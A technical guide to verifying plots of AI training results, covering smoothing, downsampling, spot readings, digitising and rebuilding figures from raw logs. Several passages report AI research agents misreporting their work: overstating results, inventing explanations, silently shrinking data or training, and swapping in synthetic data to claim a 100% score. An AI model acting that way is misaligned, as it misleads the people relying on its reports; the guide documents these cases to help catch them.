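Downsampling can remove a spike without changing any of the remaining values. If a tool plots a random sample of 1,500 points from 10,000 logged points, a one-point spike has a 15% chance of appearing. A four-point spike has about a 48% chance of leaving at least one point in the plot, but its highest point still has only a 15% chance of being included.

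Taking points at regular intervals has the same weakness. *K2-Horizon* compares the loss curves of four models by showing every 100th step, "without smoothing". The caption is accurate, but a four-step spike has only a 4% chance of including one of those steps, so the plot is not evidence of stable training. It is suitable for comparing the overall shapes of the curves, which was its purpose, and the report uses every logged step when it counts spikes.

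A loss curve can also omit the worst parts of training when a run is restarted. After a bad spike, engineers often restart from a saved copy of the model, which leaves an abandoned branch in the log. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the previous generation of these models, omits the abandoned branches from its loss curve and says so in the caption. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, 184 of the 267 spikes in the first phase were on abandoned branches. A curve without these branches correctly shows the path that led to the final model, but it makes training look far more stable than it was.

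The raw log may itself be downsampled. If the training program records the loss only every 100 steps, most short spikes won't be in the log, so comparing the figure with the log won't reveal them.

### What Weights & Biases draws by default

Many teams view their runs in Weights & Biases, a service that stores logged values and plots them in a browser. Its charts can smooth and downsample these values, and agents often fetch data from the service for their own plots.

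Weights & Biases' *Smooth line plots* describes four smoothers: a time-weighted EMA, an ordinary EMA, a running average and Gaussian smoothing. Gaussian smoothing averages the points on both sides and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The time-weighted EMA, which is the default, accounts for the horizontal distance between points, so runs with different logging intervals get similar smoothing. Its code takes the square root of the chosen setting before using it as a weight, so a setting of 0.6 wouldn't reproduce the smoothed values in the table above. An older version of the page names the ordinary EMA as the default. A reader therefore can't repeat the calculation from a caption that gives only "smoothing 0.6".

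The default downsampling method is harder to establish because the documentation is inconsistent. The current page on point aggregation gives "full fidelity" as the default, while Weights & Biases' *Line plot reference* gives random sampling. Both put the random sample at 1,500 points, but a support page puts the limit at 1,000 and says the sampled points change when the user refreshes the page. It is safest to check the chart's own setting.

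Full fidelity doesn't always draw every point. It divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. It also calculates each bucket's lowest and highest values, but shows them only as optional shading, which is off by default. If a chart splits 10,000 points into 500 buckets of 20, the line has a 5% chance of showing a one-point spike, compared with 15% for a random sample of 1,500 points. With min/max shading turned on, the spike is always visible, and zooming in far enough shows every point.

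Grouping runs can shrink a spike through two rounds of averaging. In one grouping mode, the tool divides the axis into at most 250 buckets and averages the points in each. With 10,000 points per run and 250 buckets, each bucket holds 40 points from each run, so a one-point spike in one run shrinks to 1/40 of its height. Averaging across five runs then reduces it to 1/200.

Trainy's documentation describes a tracker that, by default, plots the average of each bucket with a band from minimum to maximum. The tracker can also plot a real point from each bucket, chosen to preserve the curve's shape, so that a one-step spike stays visible.

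A script that downloads the data can lose points too. According to Weights & Biases' *Programmatic Access to Metrics*, `run.history()returns` a sample of the data, while `run.scan_history()` returns all of it. A related function for fetching many runs at once returns 500 samples per run by default. An agent that calls `run.history()` gets a table that looks normal but is missing most of the rows.

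In a forum thread called *Run.history() returns different values on almost each call*, a user describes running the same code several times and getting different results, with a maximum that didn't match the one in a CSV downloaded from the chart. If a paper reports the best score from a downsampled history, that score may be too low. The CSV isn't a safe reference either, because export limits can leave out steps. The complete history is available as a Parquet file, a compact format for tables.

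### Smoothing that nobody asked for

Someone who asks an assistant for "a clean plot of compliance over training" may want fewer gridlines and a readable legend, but the assistant could reasonably take "clean" to mean a smoother line. Smoothing is common in published code for training curves, so a model has probably learned to treat it as a normal step in plotting them. An agent that looks at its own plot and revises it has another reason to smooth, because a jagged line looks like a flaw and the image doesn't show whether the jaggedness is real.

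The assistant may add a fitted line instead. A straight line fitted to the penalty run ends at 0.13, and one fitted to the baseline ends at 0.08. The spike disappears, and the final order of the two runs reverses, as it did with the EMA. Readers tend to follow the line even if the raw points stay in the plot, and an added line can also make AI models overlook anomalies.

Most of these changes are easy to find by searching the code:

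| Text in the script | What it usually does |
|---|---|
| `ewm` | Calculates an EMA in pandas |
| `rolling` | Calculates a moving average or median in pandas |
| `convolve` | Calculates a moving average in NumPy |
| `savgol` | Fits a short polynomial within each window, in SciPy |
| `geom_smooth` | Adds a fitted trend in ggplot2, a plotting library for R |
| `polyfit`, `regplot` | Fits a straight line or polynomial |
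| `[::10]`, `.sample(` | Keeps only some of the rows |
| `.history(` | May fetch sampled data from Weights & Biases |

The names of the settings can mislead. In pandas, `ewm(alpha=0.6)` gives the *new* value a weight of 0.6, so w is 0.4. For `geom_smooth`, the method matters as well as the strength. *Visualizing trends* shows that different smoothers can give widely different curves for the same data, especially near the edges. People who keep the default may never see how much the choice matters.

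The search will miss an EMA written as a three-line loop that uses none of these names. It will also miss smoothing done by an earlier script that saved the smoothed values in a column called `rate`. Asking the assistant to "plot the raw values, with no smoothing, fitted lines or dropped points" leaves it less to guess.

### When smoothing is worth it

Training loss is noisy because each step uses a different batch of examples. When two runs differ by less than the noise, their raw lines overlap so much that nobody can tell which is lower. If the noise is independent from point to point, an exponential moving average (EMA) with smoothing weight w multiplies its standard deviation by √((1 − w) / (1 + w)) after enough steps. That halves the noise at w = 0.6 and reduces it to about 7% of its original level at w = 0.99. The smoothed line therefore shows a slow trend over 100,000 steps more clearly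 than the raw line does.

The team's spike is too large to be noise of this kind. With 500 requests per evaluation, treated as independent samples, the jump from 0.18 to 0.38 is about seven times its standard error. With only 20 requests, it would be 1.4 times its standard error and could well be chance. Smoothing would then be easier to defend, but sending more requests would be better, and a line through five evaluations hardly needs smoothing.

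Smoothing can even help to find instability. *K2-Horizon* calculates a running median m_t of the loss and the typical distance of recent values from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). It then measures how unusual each step is:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 · MAD_t)

For normally distributed noise, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation. The report flags a spike wherever z_t exceeds 5, and the small jump from 0.89 to 1.07 has a z_t of about 15. A script can run this test on the raw values and mark the flagged steps on the smoothed curve. The test needs a long series, so it wouldn't work on the team's five evaluations.

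For a smoothed plot to be honest, the raw values should stay visible behind the line. Weights & Biases does this by default with a faint line, which the user can turn off. In the team's script, the loop from the corrected legend example needs one more line:

```python
for key, run in df.groupby("run"):
    smooth = run["rate"].ewm(alpha=0.4).mean()  # w = 0.6
    ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"], "o-",
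            color=colours[key], alpha=0.4)
    ax.plot(run["step"], smooth, color=colours[key], label=names[key])
```

The raw line has to be dark enough to see, and the axis range has to include its peaks as well as the smoothed line's.

The caption should also state the smoothing method and its strength. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does this in one sentence, reporting a 3-point moving average over checkpoints evaluated every 50 steps, so a reader can work out what the plot could hide. In *K2-Horizon*, one model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell by about 28 points at a single checkpoint and recovered by the next, without any spike in the loss. A 3-point average would have shown a dip of about 9 points.

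Final values in the text should come from the raw data. The team should report 0.09 for the penalty run and 0.12 for the baseline, even if the smoothed curves in the plot end at 0.214 and 0.178. It would be better still to average several evaluations near the end and say which ones, since a single final point may be lucky. Hover labels in Weights & Biases charts can show either the smoothed or the original value, so anyone copying a number from one should check which it is.

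## Reading values off the plot and comparing them with tables

In a *spot reading*, someone reads a few values off the figure and compares them with a table of the source data. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require the plotting script, so it also works on a figure in another team's paper.

### Choosing points from the table

The checker starts with the table and writes down what the figure should show, such as "Baseline, step 800, 0.15". They then find that name in the legend, follow its line to that step, and note the height before looking at the expected value again. The name, the position and the value must all match, because a swapped legend or badly spaced steps can put correct values under the wrong name or at the wrong position.

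Someone who picks points to check from the figure rather than from the table can't pick a step that the script dropped or a peak that the axis cut off. The table should come from the raw log if possible, because a table made from the same stale file as the figure will match the figure even though both are out of date.

For the two invented runs, five readings would expose many of the errors described so far:

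| What to read | Expected | A wrong reading and its likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline at step 800 | 0.15 | 0.38 if the names are swapped |
| Penalty run at step 800 | 0.38 | About 0.31 if the script smoothed the line |
| Penalty run at step 1600 | 0.09 | 0.14 if the script read the older run |
| Right-hand end of the baseline | Step 1600, 0.12 | Step 800, 0.15 if the script sorted the steps as text |
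| Points where the lines cross | Near steps 460 and 1510 | No crossings if step 800 is missing |

Step 800 is the best place to check for swapped line labels because the gap between the lines is largest there, at 0.23, so one reading is enough. At step 100 the gap is only 0.02, and a careless reader could accept either line as the baseline. Crossings can't reveal a swap because both lines have the same value there, but they move or disappear when one of the lines changes shape.

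Reading endpoints also revealed an apparent swap between groups in a biology preprint. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared figures in such preprints with the papers' released data. One figure shows survival curves for three genotypes of an animal. The curve labelled as one genotype reaches zero first, but in the released data about 2% of that group survived to the last day, and a different group had died out. Zhang, Li and colleagues could not explain the difference from the paper or its data.

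### How precise a reading can be

On a linear axis, a point at a fraction f of the way up has the value

v = v_min + f · (v_max − v_min)

If the axis runs from 0 to 0.5 over 400 pixels, each pixel represents 0.5 / 400 = 0.00125. A reading two pixels off is wrong by 0.0025. The final gap of 0.03 between the runs covers 24 pixels, so an enlarged image shows clearly which line is lower.

On a log axis the formula is

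v = v_min · (v_max / v_min)^f

On a log axis that covers three decades, such as 0.001 to 1, in 400 pixels, each pixel multiplies the value by 10^(3/400) = 1.017, an increase of about 1.7%. This log axis is therefore less precise than the linear one for values above roughly 0.07 and more precise for values below that. People also misjudge positions between the labels on a log axis, where the point halfway between 0.1 and 1 is 0.32, not 0.55.

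Reading by eye is much less precise. If the labels are 0.1 apart and the reader can judge positions to within a fifth of that distance, each reading is accurate to about 0.02. This is enough to catch the swap at step 800, but not to confirm that the penalty run ended 0.03 below the baseline.

Before reading values off the plot, the checker should decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch, allowing for rounding in the table. A table entry of 0.12 could stand for anything from 0.115 to 0.125, a rounding error of up to 0.005. If the reading error is up to 0.0025, only a difference of more than 0.0075 is evidence of a fault.

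### How many random readings are enough

Well-chosen points expose the kinds of error that the checker has thought of. Random points can expose others. If a share p of the points is wrong, the chance that n random readings include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 10% of the points are wrong, ten readings will include at least one error 65% of the time, and 29 readings are needed to raise that to 95%. When the fraction of wrong points, p, is small, reaching 95% takes about 3 / p readings, or roughly 300 if 1% of the points are wrong.

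Ten clean readings are therefore weak evidence that a plot is correct. Even if 26% of its points were wrong, ten random readings would miss all of them 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every wrong value they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the chance of catching at least one error in ten readings, when 10% of the points are wrong, drops from 65% to 57%.

Random readings are worst at finding a single bad value. If one of 50 points is wrong, ten different points chosen at random will include it 20% of the time, and the checker would have to read 48 points to have a 95% chance of finding it. A one-step spike missing from the plot is this kind of error. The checker can check for such a spike with one reading by looking up the largest value in the table and reading that point on the plot.

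### Comparing every point by code

A program can compare every point if it has access to the figure object. The following code goes in the plotting script, just before the line that saves the image. It assumes that `expected.csv` holds the correct values, with columns for the run, step and rate.

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

expected = pd.read_csv("expected.csv")
run_for = {"Baseline": "standard", "With safety penalty": "penalty"}

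legend = ax.get_legend()
name_for = {handle.get_color(): text.get_text() for handle, text
            in zip(legend.legend_handles, legend.get_texts())}

rows = []
for line in ax.get_lines():
    run = run_for[name_for[line.get_color()]]
    rows += [(run, x, y) for x, y in zip(*line.get_data())]
shown = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=["run", "step", "shown"])

both = expected.merge(shown, on=["run", "step"], how="outer")
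print(both[~np.isclose(both["rate"], both["shown"])])
print(ax.get_xlim(), ax.get_ylim(), ax.get_xscale(), ax.get_yscale())
```

The code finds each line's name by matching its colour to the legend, as a reader would. The label that Matplotlib stores with each line is less reliable, because it stays the same even if a later call to `ax.legend()` lists the names in the wrong order.

The outer merge keeps rows that exist on only one side, so a step missing from the figure appears in the output with a blank value. The code prints all ten rows for the plot with the swapped legend and an empty table for the correct plot. If a line has no legend entry, the code stops with an error.

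The last line prints the axis limits and scales for a separate check, because the comparison doesn't detect values hidden by a clipped axis.

Even with the limits checked, someone still has to look at the saved image, because the code can't detect whether the data is visible to a reader. If two runs have identical values, one line covers the other and the plot seems to show a single run. A legend box could cover the spike at step 800, or two lines could have nearly the same shade. If two lines have exactly the same colour, the code can't match them to their names either.

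### Reading a PDF's drawing instructions

The figure object disappears when the script ends, but a PDF or SVG file can preserve most of its numbers. These vector formats store drawing instructions with coordinates for each mark, whereas a PNG stores only coloured pixels. Hamlin (2022), in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data*, suggests that a graph is probably a vector image if the reader can select the text inside it.

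To recover the data, a program reverses the calculation that placed each mark. On a linear axis, the plotting library turns a value v into a coordinate u = a·v + b. The program finds a and b from the tick marks and their labels, then calculates v = (u − b) / a for every mark. On a log axis, it uses log v in place of v.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, derived a limit on the error:

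|error| ≤ Δ / (2|a|) + ε · (|v| + |b/a|)

Here Δ is the smallest step between coordinates that the file can store, and ε is the relative error in a and b. Matplotlib writes marker positions in a PDF with ten decimal places, so the first term is tiny. The second term is much larger because tick labels are rounded. In practice, the method recovers three to four significant figures. For an axis from 0 to 0.5, an error of one thousandth of the range is 0.0005, which is less than half a pixel in the 400-pixel image.

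Sun and Xiao used the method to check a well-known estimate from the 2022 Chinchilla paper of how the best size for a language model grows with the computing power available to train it. They recovered 115 training runs from one of the paper's figures and repeated the fit. Their central estimate of the growth exponent was still about 0.5, but the confidence interval was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the published width. The wider interval agreed with a correction that other researchers had already published and the Chinchilla team had acknowledged.

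A vector file can contain points hidden behind other points. Hamlin extracted about 70,000 points, some of them completely covered, from two graphs in a retracted superconductivity paper. He tested his method on another graph for which he had the raw data, and recovered a curve largely hidden behind other measurements. This helps recover data, but it also means that a file can match its table while the printed graph hides some of the data.

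The names in a figure also need a separate check. After recovering the data, Sun and Xiao's program redraws the figure and compares its markers, lines and ticks with those in the original. It ignores text, so it would pass a figure with swapped legend labels.

### Digitising an image

If only a PNG exists, a digitising tool can convert positions in the image to data values. In WebPlotDigitizer, which is widely used, the user clicks on two known points on each axis and then on each data point. The program applies the formulas above to the pixel coordinates of those clicks.

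Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, measured how accurately people can read values off graphs. After about an hour of training, four of the researchers digitised 43 time-series graphs for which they had the original data. They read the vertical values very accurately but often placed points at the wrong time. Depending on the person, 9% to 35% of the graphs had a timing error of at least half a period, such as half a month in monthly data. A likely cause was that the tick marks in many graphs did not line up with the points.

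The four also missed at least one data point in 2% to 16% of the graphs, mostly when the line had no markers. One of them recorded their time and averaged under four minutes per graph. The results are a good reason to draw a marker at each evaluation and put the ticks at the evaluated steps.

Two smaller tests also compared digitised values with the originals. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry*, a paper on muscle tissue, reports an average deviation of 0.85% across 80 values. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two people extracted data from figures in medical trials. They matched the trials' own data 75% and 73% of the time with a digitiser, compared with 66% and 69% by eye, and took 47% less time with the digitiser.

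Zhang and colleagues used WebPlotDigitizer to do spot reading on a large scale. Four reviewers read 1,205 values off published figures and compared them with values calculated from the released data. They flagged a value for another reviewer if it differed from the calculated one by more than 2% or if they couldn't read the figure reliably. Most of the 131 flagged cases had other explanations, but in 8 figures the plot didn't seem to match its data. In one of these, a bar that should have reached 8.28 stopped at about 7.7. Clipping at the axis limit of 8 can't explain the gap, because a clipped bar would have reached that limit.

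The pipeline that selected the values had already discarded any whose reading was off by 15% or more, which would have removed the worst errors. Eight out of 1,205 is therefore not an estimate of how often figures are wrong.

### Asking a model to read the plot

A multimodal model can read values off a plot faster than a person can, but less reliably than code can read them from a table. Zhang and colleagues gave 16 models 1,119 questions about single values in real figures. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. In one chart, a bar with a value of 4.99 clearly extended past the last axis label, 4, but eight models answered exactly 4. Models also had trouble reading values between the labels on log axes, in one case reading a value of about 253 as 300.

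In a separate test with 500 questions, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave answers within 5% of the correct value 90.0% of the time when it had the paper's text and figures. When the source tables replaced the figures, that rose to 97.4%, at about a quarter of the cost. A team that has the results file should therefore let the agent read the numbers from that file and use the image only to check the plot.

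To find mismatches, the model has to report what the figure shows even when the data differ. GPT-5.6 Sol did this for all 8 figures that disagreed with their data. But at the 2% threshold, even this model would wrongly flag about a quarter of correct values, so a person has to check each flagged value.

A high extraction score doesn't guarantee that the model assigned the values to the right lines. Carstensen tested nine models on synthetic charts, and they scored between 79.1% and 96.0% for recovering the numbers. Like the data score in *DEEPCHART*, this score ignores which series each number belongs to.

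Counting the points is a useful check before comparing values. In *Plotting via Claude*, a blogger who wanted to redraw the chart with the evenly spaced dates asked Claude to turn the image back into a CSV file. The chart had 29 points, but the file had 30, with eight negative values at the right-hand end instead of seven. When asked to fix its mistakes, Claude added more, and ChatGPT did even worse. The blogger corrected the file by hand.

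The errors in the CSV were easy to find because the blogger still had the chart. If someone had used the file to check another plot, the extra point could have made a correct plot look incomplete.

### When a bar contradicts its own label

When a bar chart prints each bar's value, readers can check the bars without a table. If the axis starts at zero, dividing each bar's height by its printed value should give the same result for every bar.

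When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed two charts whose bar heights did not match their labels. One gave scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The data-visualization site FlowingData pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% had the same height, and that a bar labelled 52.8% was taller than both. The other chart showed how often models were deceptive in coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% and the bar for an older model, o3, was labelled 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

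The SWE-bench chart showed the right numbers but drew bars at the wrong heights. In the deception chart, the number for GPT-5 was wrong. OpenAI later corrected it to 16.5%, which fits the bar in the video. A careful viewer could have come close to that number from the picture, since the GPT-5 bar was about a third as tall as the one labeled 47.4%, which puts it at about 16%.

Without another source, though, the viewer couldn't have known whether to trust the bar or the label. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, described GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3, which fits the bars but contradicts the printed numbers.

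It isn't known whether an AI model drew the charts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed errors by tired people working late, but Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* notes that his statement is the only evidence for this. Either way, a plotting script can prevent this kind of mismatch. Matplotlib's `ax.bar_label()` prints each bar's height by default, whereas labels typed by hand can contradict the bars.

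Comparing bars with their labels can't show how the scores were calculated. PC Gamer reports that when OpenAI corrected the SWE-bench chart, it added a note that the results covered 477 of the test's 500 tasks. Readers need that information in the caption.

### Sentences about the figure

The text around a correct figure can describe it wrongly. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system that starts from an existing paper, tries to improve its method and writes a new paper about the result. They checked three of its papers against the code and experimental results, and two reported findings that were not evident from their figures. During development, the system also tended to describe its method as more effective than a figure showed, and it invented plausible reasons for good results in tables.

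Some of this may come from how the system worked. The writing agent received summaries of the results and another model's descriptions of the plots, so an error in a description could end up in the paper. The agent reviewing drafts also had contradictory instructions. It was supposed to report biased interpretations of plots, but also to make overstated claims more compelling instead of flagging them.

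The system used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But a polished paper isn't necessarily accurate. Miyai and colleagues also looked at papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher than the ones they selected, and found that these higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

The researchers had a program convert the results of some experiments directly into tables for the paper, which significantly reduced copying errors. A script can also insert the final rates from the results file into captions, but it can't do the same for a sentence that interprets the shape of a curve.

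The reader can check such a sentence by splitting it into claims that the table could contradict. Suppose an agent writes under the team's plot, "The penalty steadily reduces harmful compliance, which ends 25% below the baseline." The 25% is correct as a relative difference, but harmful compliance spikes at step 800, so the reduction is not steady.

*THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud in papers, distinguishes text that contradicts a figure's numbers from text that contradicts its trend. A single reading from the plot can refute a claim about a number, but checking a claim about a trend requires comparing values at every step, because the description "steadily" could fit four evaluations but not the fifth.

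Mismatches like these are familiar to peer reviewers. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected inconsistencies that reviewers had pointed out in scientific papers, and the most common were contradictions between a figure and the text or within a single figure.

The team cannot confirm every claim by reading values off the plot. If the agent writes that the spike occurred "because the penalty was too strong", the team can confirm the spike but not its cause. To test the cause, they would need another run with a weaker penalty, and preferably several with different seeds.

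## Rebuilding the figure from raw logs

Reading values off a plot shows whether it agrees with a table, but the table may come from a stale file or a faulty average. *Regeneration*, producing the figure again from the raw logs, checks every step between the log and the picture. People use the word for three different tests:

- In a *clean rerun*, the team runs the original scripts again without any of the files they produced earlier. This exposes stale data but repeats mistakes in the code, such as a swapped legend.
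- For a *second script*, someone who hasn't seen the original code writes a new version from a description of the figure. This exposes swapped names, wrong scales and unwanted smoothing.
- In a *repeat experiment*, the team produces new logs. Only this tests whether the original logs were right.

### The clean rerun

The team should do the clean rerun in an empty folder, because it needs the old figure for comparison:

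1. Copy the code, the training settings and the raw logs of the two intended runs into the folder, and make the logs read-only.
2. Clear any caches stored elsewhere on the computer.
3. Run every script between the logs and the figure, in order.
4. Compare the new figure's values with the old figure's.

Suppose the old figure shows the penalty run ending at 0.14 because the script read run 9 instead of the intended run 10. If the new folder contains only run 10's log, the rebuilt line ends at 0.09 and the mismatch reveals the error. But if someone copies the whole log folder, the scripts rebuild the results files for both runs, the filename pattern selects run 9 again, and the two figures agree even though both are wrong. The list of intended runs therefore has to come from the team's notes, not from the script.

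If a script stops because a file is missing, nothing in the project creates that file. Someone may have made it by hand, or with a script that no longer exists.

The scripts are worth running twice, because if the two runs give different values, something random is affecting the figure. For example, the error handler that produces a made-up penalty curve adds new random noise each time unless the script fixes the seed. For *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, reviewers ran the original plotting code twice with fixed software versions and complete inputs. Fixed versions matter because a change in pandas' grouping rules can move names to different lines in the plot even when the script is unchanged.

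The clean rerun reproduces the swapped legend, because the script always draws the penalty run first and labels it "Baseline". It also reproduces any clipped axes, smoothing and hard-coded values, so it can't expose any of these problems.

A deliberate change to the data can expose several of these faults. In a copy of the penalty run's log, the team marks every answer at step 800 as a refusal and rebuilds the figure. The "With safety penalty" line should fall to 0 at that step, and nothing else should move. If the "Baseline" line falls instead, the names or the data are swapped. If the values are hard-coded, nothing changes. If the script applies the EMA from the smoothing example, the point at step 800 falls only to 0.13, and the point at step 1600 moves too.

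### The second script

The second script starts from a description of the figure the team wants:

> Plot harmful compliance for run_03 and run_10 at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1600. Divide the number of answers with the verdict "complied" by the number of requests, and count unreadable answers as not complied. Label the run whose settings include a safety penalty "With safety penalty" and the other "Baseline". Use linear axes and no smoothing.

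A person should write the description of the figure from the experiment plan. If an agent writes it by summarising the original script, the description will include the script's mistakes. Whoever writes the second script gets the description, the raw logs and the training settings, but not the original script, its results file or the figure. If an agent writes the second script, it should work in a separate folder, since it might otherwise open the original script and copy it.

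The second script doesn't have to draw anything. A table is enough:

```python
import json
from collections import Counter

asked, complied = Counter(), Counter()
for run in ["run_03", "run_10"]:
    with open(f"logs/{run}/settings.json") as f:
        penalty = json.load(f)["safety_penalty"]
    name = "With safety penalty" if penalty > 0 else "Baseline"
    with open(f"logs/{run}/answers.jsonl") as f:
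        for line in f:
            row = json.loads(line)
            asked[name, row["step"]] += 1
            complied[name, row["step"]] += row["verdict"] == "complied"

for key in sorted(asked):
    print(*key, complied[key] / asked[key], asked[key])
```

This code takes each name from the run's training settings, so a legend list in the wrong order can't cause wrong labels. It also prints the number of requests behind each value. If a restarted run logged step 400 twice, the count for that step is 1,000 instead of 500.

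For the plot with the swapped legend, all ten values in the table disagree with the figure. If the original script smoothed the lines, the values match the figure at step 100 and then gradually diverge from it. The checking script produces only values, so someone still has to compare the figure's axis limits and scales with the description.

If the two scripts disagree, either could be wrong. The team can usually find out which by picking one point and counting the matching lines in the log. Sometimes both scripts are defensible and the description was unclear, in which case the caption should say which interpretation the figure uses.

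A second script can confirm a figure's values, but it can't show how the original author produced them. *SCIRIGOR* didn't accept a reconstruction as a replacement for missing original code.

### When both scripts make the same mistake

Two scripts can agree because both make the same mistake, and this is more likely if the same model wrote them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. They let several programs vote on each answer, so that a majority could correct one program's mistake. Three programs from one model achieved only 27% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

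These results don't directly measure the risk for plots. Nogueira and colleagues counted two programs as failing together if both failed the same test, even if their wrong answers differed. Comparing two plotting scripts would catch wrong answers that differ. But the problems in their study had precise specifications, which requests for plots often lack, and an unclear request makes the same misinterpretation more likely in both scripts.

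To study where shared mistakes come from, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometric error, calculating the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. The error appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, so asking for the second script in another language offers little protection against shared mistakes.

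The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 human programmers also made overlapping mistakes. A person who writes the second script can therefore also repeat a mistake from the first.

A second program is still worth having. In the study by Ron and colleagues, single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while majority votes of three programs failed on an average of 131. One program that failed on 10,469 inputs exaggerates the gain. Without it, the single-program average is about 173.

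For the team's plot, a likely mistake in both scripts is leaving out unreadable answers because the description didn't mention them. The best protection is to have a different model write the second script and a person state in advance how to handle unreadable answers, duplicates and missing steps.

### Comparing values

The code that reads values from the figure object can make the comparison, with the second script's table as its source of expected values.

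The tolerance can be very small because both scripts count the same answers, so their results should differ only by rounding in the last digits. *VisAudit*'s limit of about one billionth is reasonable. With 500 requests, one answer counted differently changes a rate by 0.002. A tolerance of 1% would hide that difference at step 800, where the rate is 0.38 and 1% of it is 0.0038.

Small mismatches can reveal differences in how the scripts handle unusual cases. Suppose 10 of the penalty run's 500 answers at step 400 are unreadable and 90 comply. One script divides by 500 and gets 0.180, while the other drops the unreadable answers and gets 0.184. The difference is too small to see on the plot, but the choice to keep or drop unreadable answers could matter a lot for a model that produces many of them.

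### What image comparison is good for

Comparing the rebuilt figure with the original as images can miss serious errors. An image-comparison test usually reduces the difference to one number, such as the root-mean-square (RMS) difference in pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a harmless change can raise that number more than a serious error does. Suppose that swapping the two names in the legend changes 0.2% of the pixels from black to white or the reverse. The RMS difference is 255 · √0.002, or about 11. If a new font changes 2% of the pixels in the same way, the difference is about 36, so a tolerance loose enough to accept the new font will also accept the swapped names.

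Image tests work better for catching unintended changes to plotting code. The team keeps a small fixed dataset and a reference image that someone has checked against it. After each code change, the test plots the same data with the same fonts and library versions, so the tolerance can be close to zero. If an agent moves the legend and accidentally swaps the names in it, the test fails, and a person looking at the highlighted differences can see both changes.

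These tests also catch faults that leave the values unchanged, such as a legend box that covers the spike. They don't help if the reference image was wrong from the start, or if the agent is allowed to replace it whenever the test fails. They are also unsuitable for new results, where the picture is supposed to change.

### Repeating the experiment

The first two tests don't check whether the logs are correct. If the grader wrongly marked polite refusals as compliance at step 800, every script will reproduce the spike.

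If the team saved the model at step 800, it can check this without retraining by sending the 500 requests again and grading the new answers. Sampling alone could move the result by about 0.06 in either direction, so a new rate of 0.35 would support the original 0.38, while 0.19 would suggest that something went wrong in the first evaluation. Retraining with a new seed tests whether the spike happens again, and the original log may be correct even if it doesn't.

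Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, propose a rule for judging whether a repeat experiment succeeded. The new method must beat or trail the baseline as it did originally, and its result m must be close enough to the original m*:

|m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε

Choosing ε is difficult. With ε = 10%, the penalty run would have to end between 0.081 and 0.099. But if both evaluations use independent samples of 500 requests, an unchanged model would miss that range about three times in five. Requiring the penalty run to finish below the baseline doesn't help much, because that would happen about half the time even if the penalty had no effect. To confirm a gap of 0.03, the team needs more requests and several seeds.

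An agent asked to repeat an experiment may also run a different one. Yu and colleagues had agents reproduce machine-learning studies in 30 long runs and found that the agents often reduced the data or the amount of training without reporting it, while the code still finished without errors. A method's real advantage can disappear with less data or training, so a faulty repeat can make a correct figure look wrong.

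Even an exact rerun of the code can reproduce a misleading result. Luo and colleagues gave one AI scientist system a test set in which 20% of the labels were wrong, so a valid score would be about 80% at most. The system reported 100% in two runs. The researchers found that it had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set. Rerunning that code would probably give 100% again.

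Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, counted such cases in code written by research agents. They started with 188 repositories from one automated research system but could check only 96, because most of the others lacked a dataset or a trained model. The code in 33 of the 96 reproduced the reported numbers, but in 8 of those 33 it did not match the report's claims. The researchers' auditing tool, which also reads the code, caught seven of these eight mismatches, all of which a rerun alone would have missed.

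In one repository, the report credited an improvement to one technique, but the code used another. The team could have a similar problem if a bug set the safety penalty's weight to zero during training. Repeating the experiment would produce the same kind of curves, and only someone reading the training code would discover that the line labeled "With safety penalty" came from a model trained without one.

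The other 63 repositories did not necessarily contain false results, because some failed for practical reasons. In one, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so the auditing tool could rerun only the last stage and got 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. Reading code can also produce false alarms. The percentages that Shen and colleagues report imply that their tool wrongly flagged the code in 16 of the 68 repositories where people had found no mismatch.

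### Records that make rebuilding cheap

People will rebuild figures more often if it takes one command. For the team, that could be `python make_figure.py run_03 run_10`, which reads the logs, calculates the averages and saves the plot. The command names the runs, so the script doesn't need a rule for finding the latest one. A file listing the exact library versions belongs with the script.

The image should also carry its *provenance*, the record of which data, code version and run produced it. This has to travel with the data. If the plotting script simply hashes the current logs, it can attach the right hashes to a plot drawn from a stale results file. Instead, the script that reads the logs should store their run names and hashes inside the results file, and the plotting script should copy them from there:

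```python
import json
import subprocess

with open("results/rates.json") as f:
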